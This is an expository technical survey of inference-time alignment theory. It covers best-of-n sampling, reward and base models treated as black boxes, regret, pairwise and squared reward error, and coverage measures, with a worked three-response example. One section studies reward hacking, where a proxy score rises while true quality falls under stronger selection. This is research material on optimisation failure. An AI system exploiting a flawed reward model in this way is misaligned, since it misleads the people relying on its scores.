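# Black-box models of the base model and the reward model in inference-time alignment

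## Inference-time alignment and the two models it uses

Inference-time alignment is a family of methods for improving a language model's answers during use, without changing the model. A program draws several candidate responses from the language model, a second model scores each one, and the program uses the scores to decide which response the user sees. The best-known method, best-of-n sampling, returns the candidate with the highest score.

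The main alternative to inference-time alignment is further training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes one such method, RLHF, in which developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs score well. Inference-time alignment keeps the reward model but skips the final step, which can avoid a lot of computation. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reported that reinforcement learning on a 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. However, inference-time alignment needs more computation each time the model is used, since generating n candidates takes roughly n times the computation of generating one.

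### The base model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Write π₀(y | x) for that probability. The model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one, so the probability of a response made of the tokens t₁, …, tₖ is a product:

π₀(y | x) = π₀(t₁ | x) · π₀(t₂ | x, t₁) · … · π₀(tₖ | x, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

Submitting the same prompt twice draws two samples from this distribution, which usually differ. Any particular long response is extremely unlikely. If a response has 500 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9 given the tokens before it, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻²³. Most best-of-n theory does not use the product form and treats a complete response as a single item with a single probability.

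The base model is the fixed language model that generates the candidate responses. Many papers call it the reference model or the reference policy (in reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that maps situations to actions, here prompts to responses). Practitioners often reserve "base model" for a model that has only been pretrained, which continues a text instead of answering a question. Here the term also covers models that have gone through instruction tuning and RLHF, as long as their parameters stay fixed afterward.

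### The reward model and the true reward

A reward model takes a prompt x and a finished response y and returns one number, the score r(x, y). Lambert summarizes the score as a measure of how good the whole answer is.

Most reward models learn from comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues, whose language models summarised Reddit posts, showed hired labelers two summaries of the same post and asked which was better. They then took a copy of a language model already trained on summaries, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained the result to make the following quantity small on average, where y⁺ is the summary the labeler chose and y⁻ the other one:

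loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a predicted probability. A gap of 0 gives each summary a 50 percent chance of being picked by a labeler, and a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring summary about a 73 percent chance. Since the formula uses only gaps, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Theoretical papers usually assume scores between 0 and some known maximum. The scorer can also be a classifier that estimates whether a solution is correct, or a second language model instructed to act as a judge, as long as it gives one number per response.

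The developer wants to raise the true reward, r⋆(x, y), which is the actual quality of the response. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) mentions that it might represent agreement with human preference, acceptance by a proof checker or success on a suite of software tests. The selection procedure never has access to r⋆ and uses r, an imperfect proxy, instead.

The summarisation project illustrates how a reward model can differ from the judgment it is meant to capture. The researchers wanted summaries that they themselves would judge good, but they could not make all the comparisons, so they hired labelers and fitted the reward model to the labelers' choices. On a sample of comparisons, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, so their own judgment was a slightly inconsistent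 target. The reward model then added a bias towards length. When an edit improved a summary and shortened it, human evaluators preferred the edited version in 76.4 percent of cases, while the larger reward model gave it the higher score in only 62.6 percent.

The true reward r⋆ may not exist as a number. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that if people only supply comparisons, those comparisons imply an ordering but don't obviously determine a numerical quality beyond it. They still assume a true reward for their analysis, as does the rest of this literature.

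### Best-of-n sampling

Given a prompt x and a whole number n, best-of-n works as follows:

1. Draw n responses y₁, …, yₙ from the base model, each independently of the others.
2. Ask the reward model for the scores r(x, y₁), …, r(x, yₙ).
3. Return the response with the highest score.

Stiennon and colleagues used the procedure in 2020 as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) applied it, with n equal to 4, 16 or 64, to a version of GPT-3 that answered questions with the help of a web browser. Human raters preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68 percent of the time. They preferred answers produced after reinforcement learning against the same reward model only 58 percent of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest that the additional attempts may themselves help, and that a browsing model benefits from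 visiting many more websites before the information it finds is evaluated.

With n = 1, the procedure gives the same distribution over responses as the base model. For larger n, it defines a new distribution, πₙ(y | x), without training a new model or changing any parameters. The choice of response depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or adding 5 to all of them doesn't change it.

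### Comparator, regret and density ratio

Theorists evaluate a selection procedure by comparing it with a comparator, a hypothetical distribution over responses π⋆(y | x) that has high true reward. The best conceivable response is often too strict a standard, because the base model may produce it so rarely that no practical number of draws would include it. The analyst can choose a more or less demanding comparator, and it does not have to be one that anyone could build.

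For any distribution q over responses to the prompt x, let J(q) be its mean true reward:

J(q) = Σ q(y | x) · r⋆(x, y), summing over all responses y

The regret of a procedure whose responses follow q is the comparator's mean true reward minus its own:

Regret(q) = J(π⋆) − J(q)

A regret of zero means the procedure does as well as the comparator on average, and a negative regret means it does better. Huang and colleagues define regret this way, for one prompt at a time. Sriraman and Block also fix the prompt but replace mean true reward with the win rate, the probability that a response beats a fresh draw from a reference distribution, with ties counting as half a win. Their version needs only the ordering of responses, so it suits cases where the size of a reward has no clear meaning.

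The comparator also has to bear some relation to what the base model can produce, and the density ratio expresses it. For a distribution q and a response y,

w(y) = q(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

is the number of times likelier the response is under q than under the base model. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 50 means that q gives the response fifty times as often. The absolute probabilities of long texts are too small to be informative, as the 500-token case above suggests, but their ratio remains easy to interpret. It also bears directly on cost. Best-of-n can only return something that the base model has generated, so if the comparator relies on responses that the base model hardly ever gives, matching it takes a great many draws. Where the base model's probability is exactly zero, no number of draws is enough.

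### Reward hacking

In this literature, reward hacking is a rise in the reward model's score accompanied by a fall in true reward. It is also commonly called overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) was an early study that compared the scores of a proxy reward model with those of a "gold" one, under best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Reward hacking is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it.

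Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, make the idea exact. Take a method with a dial that controls how hard it pursues the score; for best-of-n the dial is n. Assume that turning the dial up always raises the mean score and always moves the method further from the base model, where distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log w(y) over the method's own responses. Reward hacking occurs if there is a setting n† such that

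J(πₙ) < J(πₙ†) for every n > n†

while the mean score goes on rising. The largest such setting is the hacking threshold.

The inequality compares a setting to the threshold, not to the base model, so a procedure can be past its threshold and still return better responses on average than the base model.

Reward hacking in best-of-n comes from selection alone, since the highest of many scores is likely to be too high. Khalaf and colleagues liken this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bid tends to come from the bidder who most overestimated the item. The base model learns nothing about the reward model, although the word "hacking" may suggest a system that searches for loopholes.

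The pattern appeared early in research on training-based alignment. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against the same reward model, optimising each more strongly than the last. Labelers preferred summaries from the lightly optimised models to those from the starting model. This preference declined as optimisation increased, and at the strongest levels the reward model's scores were inversely related to human judgment.

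### Why treat the models as black boxes

The base model and the reward model are neural networks, often with billions of parameters, but the definitions above don't refer to those parameters. In the theory, the selection algorithm also can't access them and can use only responses from the base model and scores from the reward model. The exact access rules vary slightly from paper to paper.

One reason to treat the models as black boxes is generality. A theorem stated in terms of π₀, r and r⋆ applies to models of any architecture, size or training history, so long as its assumptions hold. Huang and colleagues adopt the abstraction for this reason. They measure computation by the number of responses an algorithm draws and evaluates, not by running time on a particular machine, and they take the reward model as given, errors included, without considering how it was trained. Several of the same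 researchers introduced this way of counting a year earlier in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024). They modelled it on oracle complexity in optimisation theory, which counts how often an algorithm must request information about a function before it can find the function's optimum. Counting queries lets researchers prove limits as well as guarantees, because they can analyse what any algorithm could achieve with a given number of queries.

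The other, practical reason is that many companies want to adapt a language model that belongs to somebody else and that they can reach only through an interface. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, give the example of a car manufacturer that has collected feedback from drivers and wants to improve a third-party assistant in its cars. The manufacturer cannot retrain the assistant, but it can send the same prompt repeatedly and receive a response each time. Such interfaces typically don't return token probabilities, so the manufacturer cannot compute π₀(y | x) even for a response it has already received. Best-of-n still works because none of its three steps uses that probability.

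### A running example

A small example can illustrate all of these definitions with numbers. Suppose the base model has only three possible responses to a fixed prompt: an ordinary answer, a good answer, and a flawed but persuasive answer.

| Response | Probability under the base model | True reward | Score | Probability under the comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
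| Good | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Flawed but persuasive | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A real base model spreads its probability over a huge number of responses, but three are enough here because the definitions depend only on the responses' probabilities, scores and true rewards.

The reward model scores the ordinary answer and the good answer correctly. It errs only on the worst answer, which the base model gives once in a hundred draws. That answer should get the lowest possible score, but the reward model gives it the highest and ranks it first. The comparator always gives the good answer.

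The base model's mean true reward is

J(π₀) = 0.89 × 0.3 + 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.267 + 0.090 + 0 = 0.357

This is what a user gets on average from a single draw with no selection, which is best-of-n with n = 1.

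## What an algorithm may ask of each model

Two algorithms can both treat a language model as a black box and still receive different information from it. One may get only the text of each response, while the other also gets the probability the model assigned to that text. A theorem about inference-time alignment holds for algorithms with a particular kind of access, so it matters exactly what an algorithm can request and how much computation each request takes.

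### Sample-and-evaluate access

Huang and colleagues set out access rules for inference-time alignment in 2025 by adapting the sample-and-evaluate framework, which several of them had defined the year before for a different problem. For a given prompt x, the algorithm draws n responses y₁, …, yₙ from the base model. With each response it receives two numbers:

- the likelihood π₀(yᵢ | x), which is the base model's probability for the whole response
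- the score r(x, yᵢ)

The algorithm's query complexity is n. Beyond these n queries, the algorithm has no access to either model, and it cannot choose which responses to examine. It can request a score only for a response that the base model has just produced, although a real reward model will score any text, including text that a person has written or edited.

The definition includes the likelihood because it derives from a 2024 framework that Huang and colleagues designed to study self-improvement, in which a model gets better without any outside reward model. They wanted to train a new model that nearly always gives the base model's single most probable response, a process they call sharpening. In their theory, a response's score is log π₀(y | x), so an algorithm without likelihoods would have had no scores. Their algorithm draws p prompts from a distribution, then draws n responses to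 each and observes their likelihoods. They measure the algorithm's work by the total number of responses drawn, p · n. For inference-time alignment, the 2025 definition fixes the prompt, adds the reward model's score and keeps the likelihood.

Sriraman and Block define an algorithm that draws responses independently from the base model without access to their probabilities. It can request the reward model's score for any response it has drawn, and its efficiency is measured by the number of draws. They motivate this definition with software such as vLLM, which generates many responses and evaluates reward models in parallel. The definition also fits commercial interfaces that return text without probabilities.

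### Samples and logged rewards

In the setting of Schweisthal and colleagues, the algorithm has no access to likelihoods either, but it can sample responses to any prompt and rank them with a score function. It also has a log of past use. Each entry contains a prompt, the base model's response, and a reward observed afterward, such as task success, a click or a human preference. The car manufacturer from their example might have a log of assistant replies and drivers' ratings of them.

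This setting is very different from sample-and-evaluate access because the log contains information about the true reward, though only for one response per prompt. Schweisthal and colleagues also have a different goal, which is to estimate how well best-of-n would perform before deployment. To do so, they draw a pool of extra responses to each logged prompt.

Standard methods for judging a new policy from old data multiply each logged reward by the density ratio between the new policy and the base model. Without likelihoods, a user can compute neither probability in that ratio. Schweisthal and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only the rank of a response's score among fresh draws.

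### A method as a map between distributions

Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, describe inference-time alignment without any queries. They treat a method as a map T that takes a base model's distribution π and returns a new distribution T[π]. For best-of-n, the map is

T[π](y) = n · C(y)ⁿ⁻¹ · π(y)

where C(y) is the probability that a single draw from π scores no higher than y. The formula applies when scores never tie. The same notation covers methods that use no reward model, such as self-consistency, which returns the most common answer among several samples.

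This view is useful when the base model can change. Takakura and colleagues train a base model to perform well after selection. In their example, responses are numbers between 0 and 1. One reward, 1 − y², favours responses near 0, and another, 1 − (1 − y)², favours responses near 1. A developer who ignores selection and maximises the average of the two rewards gets a model that always answers 0.5, which scores 0.75 under either reward. If the user will instead apply best-of-2 with whichever reward they prefer, Takakura and colleagues' formula for the best base model gives a model whose answers are spread evenly over the interval. The mean reward after selection is then 5/6, or about 0.83.

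However, the map doesn't specify how much computation an algorithm needs to carry it out. Suppose the map moves all probability to the highest-scoring response. In the running example, it always returns the flawed but persuasive answer. This map is well defined, but an algorithm that works from samples can't carry it out exactly. Even after 100 draws, there is a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the flawed answer has not appeared.

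The table compares the five settings.

| Setting | What the algorithm receives | What stays hidden | Measure of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | Random prompts, n responses to each, and their likelihoods | Parameters; likelihoods of responses not drawn | Prompts × responses per prompt |
| Huang and colleagues, 2025 | n responses to one prompt, with likelihoods and scores | Parameters; true reward; scores and likelihoods of responses not drawn | n |
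| Sriraman and Block | n responses to one prompt, with scores | As in the row above, plus all likelihoods | n |
| Schweisthal and colleagues | Responses to any prompt, scores, and a log with one observed reward per prompt | Parameters; all likelihoods; true reward of responses outside the log | Size of the log, and extra draws per prompt |
| Takakura and colleagues | The whole distribution π, as a mathematical object | Nothing | None |

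With other kinds of access, an algorithm can request comparisons between responses, learn the reward from data, or intervene while a response is still incomplete.

### Why theorists count queries

A fixed base model and reward model determine the highest-scoring response, but finding it takes computation, and it is hard to prove that a computation must be slow. Huang and colleagues, who faced this problem in 2024, note that finding a language model's most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case. This is strong evidence that no fast algorithm handles every case, but not a proof, because it relies on the unproven conjecture that P and NP differ. Developers also can't use NP-hardness to judge whether a particular method could be improved.

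Their solution was to count requests for information, an idea they trace to two older fields. One is optimization, where oracle complexity goes back to a 1983 book by Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin. An algorithm tries to minimise a function whose formula it doesn't have. It can name a point, and an "oracle" returns the function's value and slope there. To prove that k requests are too few, a theorist finds two functions that give identical answers to all k requests but have minima far apart. The algorithm must return the same point for both, so it is wrong about at least one. This holds however much computing the algorithm does between requests, because it has the same information in both cases.

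The other precedent is Michael Kearns's statistical query model, from learning theory. A learner in this model can query averages, such as the fraction of emails that contain a certain word and are spam, but it never receives individual examples. Each answer is correct to within some tolerance. Here too, theorists can prove, without assuming anything about computation, that certain tasks require an enormous number of queries.

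A similar argument works for the running example. Suppose an algorithm must return one of the n responses it has drawn. The good answer has a probability of 0.10, so it is missing from all n draws with probability 0.9ⁿ. When it's missing, the best response available has a true reward of 0.3. The comparator always earns 0.9, so every such algorithm has

Regret ≥ 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ

With 10 draws, the regret is at least 0.21. An algorithm needs at least 29 draws to return the good answer 95 percent of the time. These limits hold for any selection rule, even one with the true rewards.

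Query complexity is an imperfect measure of how much computation an algorithm uses. It is a lower bound on running time, since every query takes at least one step, but an algorithm could draw five responses and then compute for a year. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it only has to find the largest of n scores after making its queries. Query complexity also ignores response length, so generating ten words counts the same as generating ten thousand.

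### More access helps algorithms but can break impossibility results

An algorithm designed for limited access still works with more access, because it can ignore the extra information. But a proof that no algorithm can succeed covers only algorithms with the stated access, and allowing one more kind of request may make the task possible.

Kearns's model is a clear example. Suppose a learner must find a secret set of positions in a long string of random bits, where each string's label says whether an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1. Kearns showed that a learner restricted to statistical queries, which return only averages, needs an impractical number of queries, essentially because almost every candidate set gives the same averages. This limit doesn't apply to a learner that receives the individual strings and labels. That learner can find the set quickly, since each example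 is a linear equation and a modest number of equations identifies the set.

The 2024 work by Huang and colleagues contains a milder case. Their framework has the algorithm draw the same number of responses to every prompt. They proved that, under this restriction, sharpening a model on all but a fraction ε of prompts takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε² in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors. A simple method based on best-of-n matches this dependence. When they let the algorithm decide how many responses to draw after seeing the prompt, the number of queries became proportional to 1/ε. Reducing the failure rate from 10 percent to 1 percent then multiplies the number of queries by about 10 instead of about 100.

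The same lower bound also grows as the base model's most probable response becomes rarer. Huang and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can sometimes avoid this dependence too, if the model class has suitable structure. Exploration goes beyond the original access rules because the algorithm is not limited to responses the base model produces.

A guarantee applies to a real system if the system offers at least the access that the theorem assumes, while an impossibility result applies if the system offers at most that access. Sriraman and Block's guarantee for best-of-n therefore carries over to the 2025 framework, which offers the same access plus likelihoods. Their impossibility results don't automatically carry over, because those results are for algorithms without access to likelihoods.

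One lower bound still holds when the algorithm has access to likelihoods, judging by the proof that Sriraman and Block sketch. It limits how low a regret, measured by win rate, any algorithm can guarantee. The proof takes the algorithm's output distribution as given, however it was produced, and constructs a true reward on which that distribution does badly. Likelihoods could change the distribution but would not prevent this construction. The proof assumes that no individual response has positive probability, which is an idealisation because every response from a real language model does. Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound on the number of draws. Applying that bound to a system with likelihoods would require checking whether its proof relies on their absence.

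### What likelihoods change in the 2025 results

The main algorithm in the 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues, Inference-Time Pessimism, never uses the likelihoods that the framework provides. It aims to sample from a distribution of the form

q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · w(y), with w(y) = max{0, (r(x, y) − λ) / β}

Here β is a setting that controls how strongly the algorithm favours high scores, and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm does not need likelihoods from the base model, although the formula contains π₀(y | x). It draws its candidates from that model, so each response already turns up with frequency π₀(y | x). The algorithm only has to accept each candidate with a probability proportional to w(y), which depends on the score alone. It estimates λ from the scores of a first batch of draws.

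In the running example, suppose an algorithm always accepts a response that scores 0.9 or more and accepts a response that scores 0.3 one time in ten. Accepted responses are then ordinary, good and flawed in the proportions 0.089 : 0.10 : 0.01. About half of them are good, compared with a tenth of the base model's responses. The algorithm has reweighted the base model's distribution without being given the probabilities 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01.

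The guarantee for Inference-Time Pessimism therefore also holds under Sriraman and Block's narrower access. However, the algorithm needs to know the highest possible score, which it uses to set the acceptance probabilities. It also draws a second batch, from which it chooses the final response, so a run with the sample size set to n can use up to 2n + 1 draws. The theory ignores constant factors like this one, but they matter to a company that pays for each response.

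Another algorithm could still benefit from likelihoods. In the running example, a rule could discard any response with a probability below 0.05 and then pick the highest score. It would never choose the persuasive but flawed answer if it had an alternative, and with 10 draws its mean true reward would be 0.69, almost exactly the maximum that the 0.9ⁿ argument allows. But if the persuasive answer had a true reward of 1, the rule would still discard it, even though it would be the best of the three responses. The likelihoods and scores would be the same in both cases, and the algorithm can't request anything else that would distinguish them.

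Huang and colleagues turn this difficulty into a general lower bound on regret. It grows with the reward model's error and with the rarity of the comparator's responses under the base model. In their proof, the reward model gives every response a score of zero, which makes the scores uninformative. The algorithm's output distribution q can then depend only on the base model. With q settled, the proof chooses a comparator π⋆ and this true reward:

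r⋆(y) = r(y) + c · (π⋆(y) − q(y)) / π₀(y)

The true reward is higher for responses the comparator gives more often than the algorithm does, and lower for those it gives less often. The constant c keeps the reward model's mean squared error within the permitted amount. Dividing by π₀(y) puts the largest differences on rare responses, where they add little to that average.

The proof holds even if the algorithm can make unlimited queries and has a complete list of likelihoods, because none of that information depends on r⋆. Information about the true reward would invalidate the proof. An algorithm with the kind of logged rewards that Schweisthal and colleagues assume could adjust q in response to r⋆, so the lower bound does not directly apply to it.

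The 2025 paper also proves a lower bound on the number of queries, using a simpler fact. The chance that a particular response y appears among n draws is at most n · π₀(y | x), so if the algorithm must return one of its draws, its density ratio w(y) can't exceed n. The comparator in the running example has a density ratio of 10 on the good answer, so no algorithm of this type can match it with fewer than 10 draws. Likelihoods don't help here either, because knowing that the good answer has a probability of 0.10 doesn't make it appear any sooner.

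Huang and colleagues state the requirement to return a drawn response in an appendix, not in the main definition of the framework. There they define a selection algorithm as one that receives the drawn responses and their scores and returns one of those responses. They state the theorem for any algorithm that makes at most n queries, but the proof covers only selection algorithms. A program that merges two drafts, or corrects an arithmetic mistake in one of them, can return a text that the base model would almost never have produced, so the density ratio can exceed n.

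### Independent draws and a fixed prompt

The calculations above multiply probabilities, as in 0.9ⁿ, which is valid only because the draws are independent. Every response comes from the same distribution π₀(· | x), whatever the earlier responses were. Sriraman and Block call the use of many separate outputs parallel scaling and contrast it with serial scaling, in which a model produces one much longer output. The framework allows a long chain of reasoning within a single response, but the whole response counts as one draw.

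Both frameworks for choosing a response also fix the prompt. Sriraman and Block argue that this loses no generality, since a bound that holds for each prompt also holds on average over prompts. But the average doesn't show how many responses to draw for a particular prompt. Huang and colleagues caution that it may be impossible to know the n beyond which best-of-n starts to get worse, especially for an individual prompt.

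Because the prompt is fixed, the algorithm also cannot reword the question, add an instruction, or show the model its first draft and request a better one. A revised response would come from π₀(· | x′), where x′ is a new prompt that includes the draft. A response that is very rare under the original prompt may be common under x′, so the lower bounds on n do not apply to systems that revise their drafts.

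## Reward error and coverage: the numbers that stand in for the models

Theorems about inference-time alignment must assume something about the quality of both models, because no selection rule could help if the scores were unrelated to true reward or the base model never produced a good response. Theorists therefore summarise each black box with a number. For the reward model, they use an error that measures how far the scores depart from the true reward. For the base model, they use a measure of coverage, which compares its probabilities with the comparator's. These numbers omit much of the models' behaviour, so the same guarantee applies to two reward models with the same error, even if they make quite different mistakes.

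The prompt stays fixed until the last part of this section, so the formulas leave out x.

### Squared error and pairwise error

Huang and colleagues use the squared reward error, which is the mean squared gap between score and true reward on responses from the base model:

ε² = Σ π₀(y) · (r(y) − r⋆(y))²

In the running example, only the flawed answer contributes, so the squared error is 0.01 × 1² = 0.01, and its square root ε is 0.1.

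A developer can reduce this error by fitting the reward model to ratings or preferences on the base model's own responses, which is already common practice. Huang and colleagues call this error measure arguably the most common way to formalise reward mismatch, but acknowledge that it may not be the tightest, in which case their bounds are looser than necessary.

Sriraman and Block object that squared error depends on the scale of the scores, while best-of-n depends only on their order. Suppose a different reward model gives each response in the running example exactly half its true reward: 0.15, 0.45 and 0. It ranks all three responses correctly, so best-of-n always returns the best response among its draws. Yet its squared error is

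0.25 × (0.89 × 0.3² + 0.10 × 0.9²) ≈ 0.040

which is four times the error of the original reward model, the one that ranks the worst answer first.

Their alternative is the pairwise error. For a scoring function r and two responses y and y′, let φᵣ(y, y′) be 1 if r(y) is higher than r(y′), ½ if they tie, and 0 otherwise. The pairwise error is

ε_pw = mean of | φᵣ(y, y′) − φᵣ⋆(y, y′) | over two independent draws from the base model

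A reversed comparison counts as 1, and a tie under only one of the two functions counts as ½. In the running example, the reward model gets a comparison wrong exactly when one draw is the flawed answer and the other is not, which happens with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198. The model with the halved scores has a pairwise error of zero.

Pairwise error also fits the way developers usually train reward models, by comparing responses. Large score gaps are hard to measure under the Bradley–Terry model, which is the σ formula that turns a score gap into a predicted preference. A gap of 5 gives the better response a 99.3 percent chance of winning and a gap of 10 gives it a 99.995 percent chance, so a developer would need hundreds of comparisons to tell the two gaps apart, even though the ranking is the same in both cases. Sriraman and Block note that the data needed to learn numerical rewards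 can grow exponentially with the largest reward. They suggest that a trained reward model may have a much smaller pairwise error than squared error. This is plausible but not always true, and in the running example the pairwise error is about twice the squared error.

The argument from scale is also limited, because it holds only for selection algorithms that use the ranking alone. Sriraman and Block write that multiplying the scores by a positive constant changes nothing for any selection algorithm, but Inference-Time Pessimism is a counterexample. It accepts a response with a probability proportional to (r(y) − λ)/β, so doubling every score while keeping β fixed has the same effect as halving β. The size of the scores matters for a rule of this kind, so it makes sense to use an error that reflects it.

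### Why neither error bounds the other

Sriraman and Block give two constructions to show that a small value of one error implies nothing about the other.

They set r = c · r⋆ for some positive constant c to get a pairwise error of zero with a large squared error. The ranking is perfect, but the squared error is (c − 1)² times the mean of r⋆², which grows without limit as c grows. This unlimited growth requires scores with no upper limit, although the rest of their paper assumes a known maximum. With a maximum of R, the squared error cannot exceed R², but it can still be misleading, as the halved scores show.

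To get the opposite, they use a base model that gives an excellent response with probability p and otherwise gives one of many mediocre responses. The excellent response has the maximum true reward, and the mediocre ones have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and δ/2, where δ is small. The reward model adds δ to the true reward or subtracts δ from it, depending on a fair coin flip. Every score is off by δ, so the squared error is δ².

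Now compare two mediocre responses. Half the time their coin flips agree, and the order of the scores is correct. Otherwise the coins push the scores 2δ apart. This outweighs the true difference, which is at most δ/2, so the coins alone decide the order and get it wrong half the time. Both draws are mediocre with probability (1 − p)², so

ε_pw ≥ (1 − p)² / 4

With p = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the squared error is 0.0001 but the pairwise error is at least 0.2025. As δ shrinks, the squared error approaches zero, but the pairwise error stays above 0.2.

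The coin flips depart slightly from the usual framework, in which each response has one fixed score, but a fixed reward model can have the same defect. If it gives each mediocre response the score δ/2 − u, where u is the response's true reward, it reverses the order of the mediocre responses. It then gets every comparison between two of them wrong, while its squared error stays below δ²/4.

These mistakes hardly affect mean true reward, because the responses the reward model confuses are almost equally good. They can have a large effect on win rate, which counts a narrow loss the same as a heavy one. The appropriate measure of reward error therefore depends on whether regret is defined by mean true reward or by win rate.

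Sriraman and Block also prove that pairwise error is not enough to control regret in mean true reward. In their proof, the reward model gives the same top score to a whole group of responses, so an algorithm can't use the scores to tell them apart. They set the true reward to zero on a small part of the group, chosen to contain the responses the algorithm favours most, and make it very high on the rest. The pairwise error is small because the base model rarely produces the zero-reward responses. The regret can still be arbitrarily large because the true reward has no upper limit. If the true reward has a maximum, the regret that this construction guarantees shrinks along with the pairwise error.

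### Four measures of coverage

Both errors describe responses that the base model typically gives. The comparator may prefer responses that the base model gives only rarely, so the theory also needs a number for the distance between the two. The four measures in use all start from the density ratio w(y) = π⋆(y) / π₀(y):

- **Average coverage**, C = Σ π⋆(y) · w(y), is the mean density ratio over the comparator's own responses.
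- **Uniform coverage**, C∞, is the largest density ratio of any response.
- **The tail measure**, Cov_M, is the probability that a response from the comparator has a density ratio of at least M.
- **The excess-mass divergence**, E_M = Σ π₀(y) · max{0, w(y) − M}, is the part of the comparator's probability that lies above M times the base model's.

Despite the name, a larger coverage value means the base model covers the comparator less well. Average coverage is 1 if the two distributions are identical and more than 1 otherwise. Subtracting 1 gives the χ²-divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

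In the running example, the comparator gives only the good answer, with a density ratio of 10, so its average and uniform coverage are both 10. Cov_M is 1 for M up to 10 and 0 beyond that. The excess mass is

E_M = 0.10 × (10 − M) = 1 − M/10 for M up to 10

and zero for larger M.

The measures can differ much more for other comparators. Suppose a base model gives a particular brilliant response once in a million draws, and a comparator copies the base model 99 percent of the time and gives that response the other 1 percent.

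| Measure | Running example | Comparator with one very rare response |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | 10 | about 10,001 |
| Average coverage | 10 | about 101 |
| Cov_M at M = 5 | 1 | 0.01 |
| E_M at M = 5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Measured by average or uniform coverage, the comparator with the rare, brilliant response is much harder to match than the one in the running example. It is easier to match by the other two measures, because an algorithm that ignores that response still reproduces 99 percent of the comparator's behaviour.

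For any comparator and any positive M, the four measures satisfy

E_M ≤ Cov_M ≤ C / M ≤ C∞ / M

The left-hand inequality holds because E_M equals Cov_M minus M times the base model's probability of a response with w(y) ≥ M. The middle one is Markov's inequality: if the density ratio reaches M with probability Cov_M, its mean is at least M · Cov_M. The last one holds because a mean cannot exceed a maximum. The example of the very rare response shows that none of these inequalities can be reversed in general.

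Uniform coverage is the strictest measure, and Huang and colleagues expect it to be far larger than average coverage in most cases. Language models compute probabilities as normalised exponentials, and for such distributions uniform coverage can be exponentially large while average coverage stays modest. Sriraman and Block add that a limit on the largest ratio becomes less plausible as responses get longer, except perhaps where a response is simply right or wrong.

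They prefer E_M because it directly measures what sampling can achieve. E_M is the smallest possible total variation distance between the comparator and a distribution whose density ratio never exceeds M. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of responses. In the running example with M = 5, the closest such distribution gives the good answer half the time, so E_M is 0.5. Any rule that returns one of n draws has a density ratio of at most n, so it cannot get closer to the comparator than E_M with M = n. This result draws on *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023), which gave the first sharp guarantees for imitating one distribution with samples from another when the density ratio may be unbounded.

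### From errors on typical responses to errors on selected ones

A selection rule changes which responses users see, so the reward model's error on the selected responses matters more than its average error on the base model's responses. An inequality that combines squared error with average coverage relates the two errors. Sriraman and Block consider average coverage a somewhat ad hoc choice because the theory uses it for its natural fit with squared error.

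Let q be any distribution over responses, with density ratio w(y) = q(y)/π₀(y) and average coverage C(q). Let Δ(y) = |r(y) − r⋆(y)| be the size of the reward model's error on y. We want to bound the mean of Δ under q.

1. Since q(y) = π₀(y) · w(y), the mean error is Σ q(y) Δ(y) = Σ π₀(y) w(y) Δ(y).
2. Split each term into two factors: Σ [√π₀(y) · w(y)] · [√π₀(y) · Δ(y)].
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the product of the square roots of the two sums of squares. The mean error is therefore at most √(Σ π₀(y) w(y)²) · √(Σ π₀(y) Δ(y)²).
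4. The sum in the left-hand root equals Σ q(y) w(y), which is C(q). The sum in the other root is the squared reward error ε².

The result is

mean error under q ≤ √( C(q) · ε² )

If a distribution has an average coverage of 100, the reward model's mean error on it is at most ten times ε.

In the running example, the bound is tight for a procedure that always returns the flawed answer. Its coverage is 1/0.01 = 100, so the bound is √(100 × 0.01) = 1, which equals the reward model's error on that answer. The inequality therefore cannot be improved without further assumptions. The bound is loose for the comparator, where it is √(10 × 0.01) ≈ 0.32 but the actual error is zero because the reward model scores the good answer correctly. Best-of-n has a density ratio of at most n, so the reward model's mean error on its output is at most √(n · ε²). The regret bounds for best-of-n rely partly on this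 result.

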